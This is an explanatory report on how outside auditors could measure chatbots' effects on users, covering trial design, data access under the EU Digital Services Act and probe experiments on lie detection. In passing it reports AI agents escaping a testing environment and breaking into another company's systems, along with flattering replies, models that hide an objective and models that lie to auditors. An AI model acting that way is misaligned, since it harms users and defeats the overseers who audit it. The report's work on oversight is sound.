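A feed selects from existing posts, so researchers can list, label and reorder the candidates, as the browser-extension experiments did. A chatbot writes a new reply for each person, so researchers have no list of alternatives to inspect, and the same question can get a different answer the next time. Batista and Griffiths see generated replies as a new kind of risk, because a search engine can only filter what others have written, while a chatbot can produce support for whatever its user believes.

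Users also help shape what the chatbot writes. If the update encourages people to talk about their relationships, those who do so in the treatment group will differ from those who do so in the control group. An auditor who compares only conversations about relationships would therefore lose the benefit of random assignment. It is safer to compare all users by assigned group, or to set the topics in advance.

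Memory makes each user's chatbot increasingly different from other users' chatbots. To test the effect of memory, *Tailored to you* (2026) had people seek relationship advice on five consecutive days from one of three chatbots. One forgot everything between sessions, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third received a summary of a questionnaire they had filled in at the start. Comparing the last two can help show whether any effect comes from the chatbot knowing about the user or from what it learns in conversation. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, access to earlier conversations mostly had no effect on users, but the trial lasted only a month.

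Influence can also build up so slowly that no single reply looks wrong. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who shows ten signs of depression. In one conversation, the signs may only reflect curiosity, but spread over ten weekly conversations, they may point to a serious problem. An auditor who samples single replies or conversations would miss the pattern, so the records need to link each person's conversations and include their dates.

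Chatbots are easier to study than feeds in one respect, because most conversations with them are private. The feed experiments could miss effects that spread through other people's posts. If the company freezes both versions of the chatbot during a trial, one user's conversations have little effect on what another user sees, so assigning individual users to versions should capture more of the total effect.

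## The data and access an auditor would need

The trial designed above needs the company's cooperation because only the company can assign its users to different versions of a chatbot and record who got which. Companies probably already keep much of the data the auditor needs, such as conversation logs. It is harder to get a company to run a comparison that somebody else has chosen.

### What to ask for and how to protect users

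| What the auditor needs | Why | Privacy risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment records, showing which version each user got and when | Nobody can compare the groups as assigned without them | They reveal who uses the chatbot | Replace account names with random codes |
| Exposure and conversation logs | They show what users saw and whether they got the right version | People tell chatbots about their health, and about other people | Run classifiers in a secure environment and release only totals |
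| A dated register of changes to the model and the system around it | Either version may change during the trial | An entry about a tiny test group could identify its members | Give the group's size but no user details |
| Results of the company's own experiments | They may already show harm | Results for very small groups can expose individuals | Withhold results for groups of fewer than, say, 50 people |
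| The power to request a new randomised comparison | The company may never have tested for the suspected harm | Screening for vulnerable users creates new records of who is depressed or lonely | Get consent first and keep the answers from the company |
| Linkage to surveys, with users' consent | Logs don't show whether people have become lonelier | Anyone holding both files could connect answers to names | Have a separate organisation run the surveys |

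Without assignment records, an auditor would have to ask users which version they had. If 20% of each group answered wrongly, the study would need 2.8 times as many people (1 / (0.8 − 0.2)²). The same formula applies when participants influence each other.

The register has to cover everything that shapes a reply, including the chatbot's standing instructions, memory and safety filters. In April 2025, OpenAI first tried to reduce ChatGPT's flattery by changing its standing instructions, and a list of model versions would not have shown that change.

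The company should also list all its relevant experiments, including abandoned ones, so that it can't publish only the reassuring results. In the earlier example, a trial with 1,000 people per group had a 27% chance of detecting a real harm of 0.06 SD. If a company ran five such trials, at least one would almost certainly show no significant harm, and the company could publish only that one.

Linking surveys to logs is the most delicate step. It could work like this:

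1. A survey organisation recruits users, explains the study and asks for their consent. It gives each participant a random code.
2. The company learns which accounts belong to which codes, but never sees the survey answers.
3. The company sends the assignment records and logs to a secure environment, labelled only with the codes. The survey organisation sends the answers, labelled the same way.
4. The auditor analyses the combined data there, and a reviewer checks all results before they leave.

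Codes don't fully protect conversations, because a user may mention an employer or name a partner who hasn't consented. For most outcomes, the auditor can avoid this problem by using only assignment records and survey answers. When the text matters, a classifier can count flattering replies without anyone reading them, which is how OpenAI's researchers measured signs of emotional use.

### Four routes to access

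| Route | What it can provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary partnership | Internal data and new experiments | The company decides what to allow |
| Legal right | Internal data that already exist | Slow, and limited to certain services |
| Court discovery or subpoena | Documents the company never meant to publish | Usually comes after the alleged harm, and much may stay secret |
| Data gathered from users | What volunteers saw, did and felt | Volunteers may be unusual, and the researcher can't assign the company's internal versions |

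Partnering with a company is the most direct way for an auditor to get a new randomised comparison of versions of the company's system. Meta's 2020 experiments came from such a partnership, and Wagner objected that the academics were independent only by Meta's permission.

Outside investigators may get only limited access even after a serious incident. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho describe the only external investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

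Courts can force a company to disclose internal documents, which is how the public learned of Project Mercury. But lawyers choose documents that support their case, and a court can't obtain data that nobody collected. Researchers who gather data from users, for example with browser extensions, don't need the company's permission. They can also pay people to stop using a chatbot, but they can't compare the chatbot with an earlier version that the company has withdrawn.

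### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union has created a legal right to some of this data. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Before the DSA, researchers depended on whatever access companies volunteered, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

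Article 40 lets regulators require a company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. Researchers can apply directly to a company for public data, such as posts. They can also ask a regulator to approve them as "vetted researchers", who can get internal data to study systemic risks, meaning broad dangers to things such as elections, public health or fundamental rights.

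The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the procedure for vetted researchers:

1. Researchers apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of relevant commercial interests, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results free of charge.
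2. The coordinator in the country where the company is established has 80 working days, or 16 weeks, to decide whether to send the company a formal request. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
3. The company can ask for changes, for example because it doesn't have the data or because access would create a serious security risk. The coordinator decides.
4. If the company disagrees, it can ask for mediation at its own expense, though the coordinator may refuse. Requesting mediation, appointing a mediator and mediating can add up to 65 working days, or 13 weeks.

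The Commission's examples of data that researchers can request cover much of what an auditor would need, including records of what individual users saw and did, the results of A/B tests, and logs of changes to moderation systems. The data catalogue that companies must publish need not be complete, and researchers can request data it leaves out. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that researchers outside the EU can also apply, as long as they study risks within the EU.

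The procedure is better suited to studying lasting effects than to responding to an emergency, because the first decision on a data request can take 16 weeks. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days.

The right to request internal data took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), by Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, describes the preparations, drawing on an 18-month pilot programme and meetings with platforms. Several companies were reluctant to share data directly. One suggestion was that researchers state their hypotheses and the platforms test them, the arrangement Wagner criticised. Some companies alluded to possible legal action. This is one side's account of the meetings, since Pierri and colleagues want more access.

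They also describe a funding trap in which researchers often need data to win a grant, but need a grant to pay for the long process of getting the data. Still, vetted access has begun. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that by September 2026 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was using it to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, take readers away from news sites.

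### What research interfaces leave out

The route for public data has been studied more, and the evidence shows large gaps. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, compared what two platforms show users with what they give researchers. They ran one fake account on Instagram before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok before the 2025 German election, and saved everything the platforms sent. They then searched for the same posts through the official research interfaces, which let approved researchers search a platform's data.

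The interfaces returned about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. For those posts, they supplied 17% of the data fields that a user's browser receives on TikTok and 42% on Instagram.

The Instagram figure is probably out of date. For much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which ruled out 49% of the posts in the feed. It has since lowered the threshold to 100 followers, which would rule out 2.5%. On TikTok, 23% of the posts had gone offline by early March 2025, so deleted and hidden posts may explain most of the gap. Bekavac and Mayer can't say exactly how much each cause contributed, because the platforms don't give reasons for missing posts.

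Deletions can also bias a study. By March, 54% of the political TikTok posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. If half the posts in a feed had been political, a researcher who reconstructed the feed from the surviving posts would estimate that about 40% were political (0.54 / (0.54 + 0.79)).

The figures for data fields are harder to interpret. The Instagram figure comes from a single post, and many of the missing fields may be useless. But judging by their names, some seem to record fact-checking labels or reduced distribution, which an auditor would want to know about.

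The European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included inadequate access for researchers. It has also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok broke their obligations to give researchers access to public data.

Even a complete interface of this kind would not be enough to measure effects on users, because it provides posts but not data on who saw them or how those people felt afterwards. It would be even less useful for auditing chatbots, since most conversations are private.

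### The law can compel disclosure, but not a new experiment

Article 40 gives vetted researchers access to data, so a researcher could obtain the results of a company's A/B test of a flattering chatbot. But if the company measured only thumbs-up ratings and return visits, the results would not show whether users became more dependent. The delegated act has no procedure for ordering the company to randomise its users for a new test, and the company can object to a request on the grounds that the data don't exist.

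This gives companies an incentive not to measure harm, because they then have nothing to disclose. Measuring it, as Meta did in Project Mercury, creates evidence that others can use against the company.

Researchers might get around the problem by adding their own surveys to an experiment the company is already running. They would recruit a panel of users, survey them regularly and, with the users' consent, ask for their assignment records. This might work for a test that splits users evenly, but companies often test changes on a small share of users. If 1% of users get the new version, a panel of 10,000 people would include about 100 of them. The panel would need about 220,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers would also have to know about the test early enough to survey people before it ended.

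Regulators might have more leverage. The largest services have to assess the risks they pose, including risks to users' mental well-being. A regulator could reasonably doubt an assessment that relied on satisfaction ratings when the company could easily have run a randomised comparison of well-being. It is unclear whether the Commission could require a particular experiment.

### How much of ChatGPT the law covers

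On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. It was the first AI chatbot to come under these rules (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). These include annual independent audits and giving vetted researchers access to internal data (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). The Commission can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its global annual revenue for breaking the rules.

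The designation rests on ChatGPT's 159.1 million monthly search users in the EU. Many conversations don't involve a web search, and nobody yet knows how far the rules cover them. Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the rules should apply when a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, but may not when the user discusses whom to vote for.

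There are arguments for and against the designation covering ChatGPT's chat function. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* points out that the designation names ChatGPT as a whole. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", which could include the chat function. But they also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for private messaging.

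A narrow reading would leave out many of the conversations that matter most. The trials of personal conversations and of sycophancy mainly concerned advice and emotional support, which a chatbot can give without searching the web. Suppose a user discusses leaving a job over twenty messages and ChatGPT searches once, for salary figures. A researcher who got only that exchange would miss any flattery in the other nineteen. A narrow reading would also make randomised comparisons harder to analyse. If an update makes ChatGPT search more often, the conversations with searches are no longer comparable between versions, even if OpenAI assigned the users at random.

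### What more access, data or computing power can buy

Auditors and companies argue mostly about access to the model itself, which is more useful for some audits than others. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks, called probes, to do three audit tasks. They varied how much of the audited model's internal activity the probe received (access), how many queries or conversations it had (data), and how large the probe was (compute).

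In one task, called "manipulation detection", the developer cheats the auditor by passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The task has nothing to do with influencing users.

| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Data and compute |
| Detecting falsified answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Access, including to the layer nearest the input |
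| Detecting lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one internal layer, nearest the output |

A larger probe reduced the average error on the gap between groups by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With the larger probes, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information needed to estimate it.

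For the other two tasks, the score is the probability that the probe ranks a random dishonest case above a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the model's final yes-or-no answer scored about 0.5 at detecting falsified answers, however much data it had. Full access raised the score by about 0.19 on average.

In lie detection, more training data could partly make up for less access to the model. A probe given the reply's text and word probabilities, but no internal layers, scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 conversations. With access to one internal layer, a probe scored 0.92 after training on 100 conversations and 0.98 after 3,000.

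These results suggest that an auditor could sometimes accept less access from a company in return for more data. The amount of extra data needed to make up for less access may be different for commercial chatbots, because the classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny and the lie detectors were trained on models that researchers had told to deceive.

None of the tasks measured effects on people. But an average treatment effect is also a difference between two averages, so an auditor measuring that effect will probably gain more from adding participants than from looking inside the model.

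An auditor relying on the company's logs also needs to know that they are genuine, as the task on falsified answers suggests. Participants could export some of their own conversations for comparison with the logs. If 1% of the company's records were false, checking 300 at random would find at least one false record 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The company would also know which accounts were in the linked survey and could give them a better version of the chatbot than everyone else. The auditor should therefore recruit some other users without telling the company, and check that their chatbots behave in the same way as those of the survey participants.

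### What a model's internals could add

Access to a model's internals becomes more useful once a trial has found harm and the auditor wants to explain it. Suppose an update makes people more certain of mistaken beliefs. The model may agree with them because it has the facts wrong, or it may agree even though its internal activity shows that it has the right answer. A lie detector could in principle distinguish these two cases.

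Existing detectors aren't reliable enough to do this alone. With the most data and full access, Goyal and colleagues' probes scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind, in which a model changes its answer under pressure, the probes for two of the language models did no better than chance. Training on more data usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie. An auditor would first have to test a detector on known examples of sycophancy, since flattery that a model learned from users' ratings may look different inside the model from a lie told on instruction.

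Access to a model's internals could also help an auditor investigate incentives and intent, which outcome experiments can't reveal. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which one team had a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training data, while another team could only send it queries. Only the first team found the model's hidden objective. The exercise doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. If it was the training data, an auditor investigating a flattering chatbot might learn more from the ratings used to train it than from its internal activity.

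An auditor with the model's weights could also vary the strength of its flattery directly, as Kirk and colleagues did with relationship-seeking. But the company could keep the weights, make the adjustments itself and give the auditor five versions labelled A to E.

### Developers' objections

Companies have reason to worry about exposing trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues note that someone who can only query a model may still be able to extract some of its training data or train a rival model on its replies. A register describing every change in training would reveal even more. But a trial of effects on users requires very little of this information. The auditor needs to know which users got which version, and whether either version changed during the trial. The company can describe the changes to the auditor in confidence and publish only their dates. The Commission takes a similar view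 in the delegated act, under which commercial interests can justify stricter conditions of access but not an automatic refusal.

The privacy objection is strongest for conversation logs, because a leak could do more damage than the harm the auditor is looking for. The delegated act lets coordinators require a secure environment, where each researcher logs in individually and the operator records access. Asking for less data protects users more reliably, because the auditor can't leak data it never receives. The objection is weaker for the aggregate results of past A/B tests, which need not include information about individuals.

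A trial would cost much less than a large platform's overall compliance. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites estimates that compliance costs a single large platform between $150 million and €260 million a year. Paying $50 to each of the 17,200 people in the earlier design would cost $860,000, plus staff and computing. Large companies already have the systems to assign users at random and record the results.

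Outside researchers may find the cost harder to bear than the company. If they have to pay for the participants, the secure environment and the legal advice, only a few well-funded groups will be able to use their right of access. Small developers have a better case for an exemption from full trials. Article 40 already leaves out services with fewer than 45 million users, but a companion chatbot with a few million devoted users could still do serious harm.
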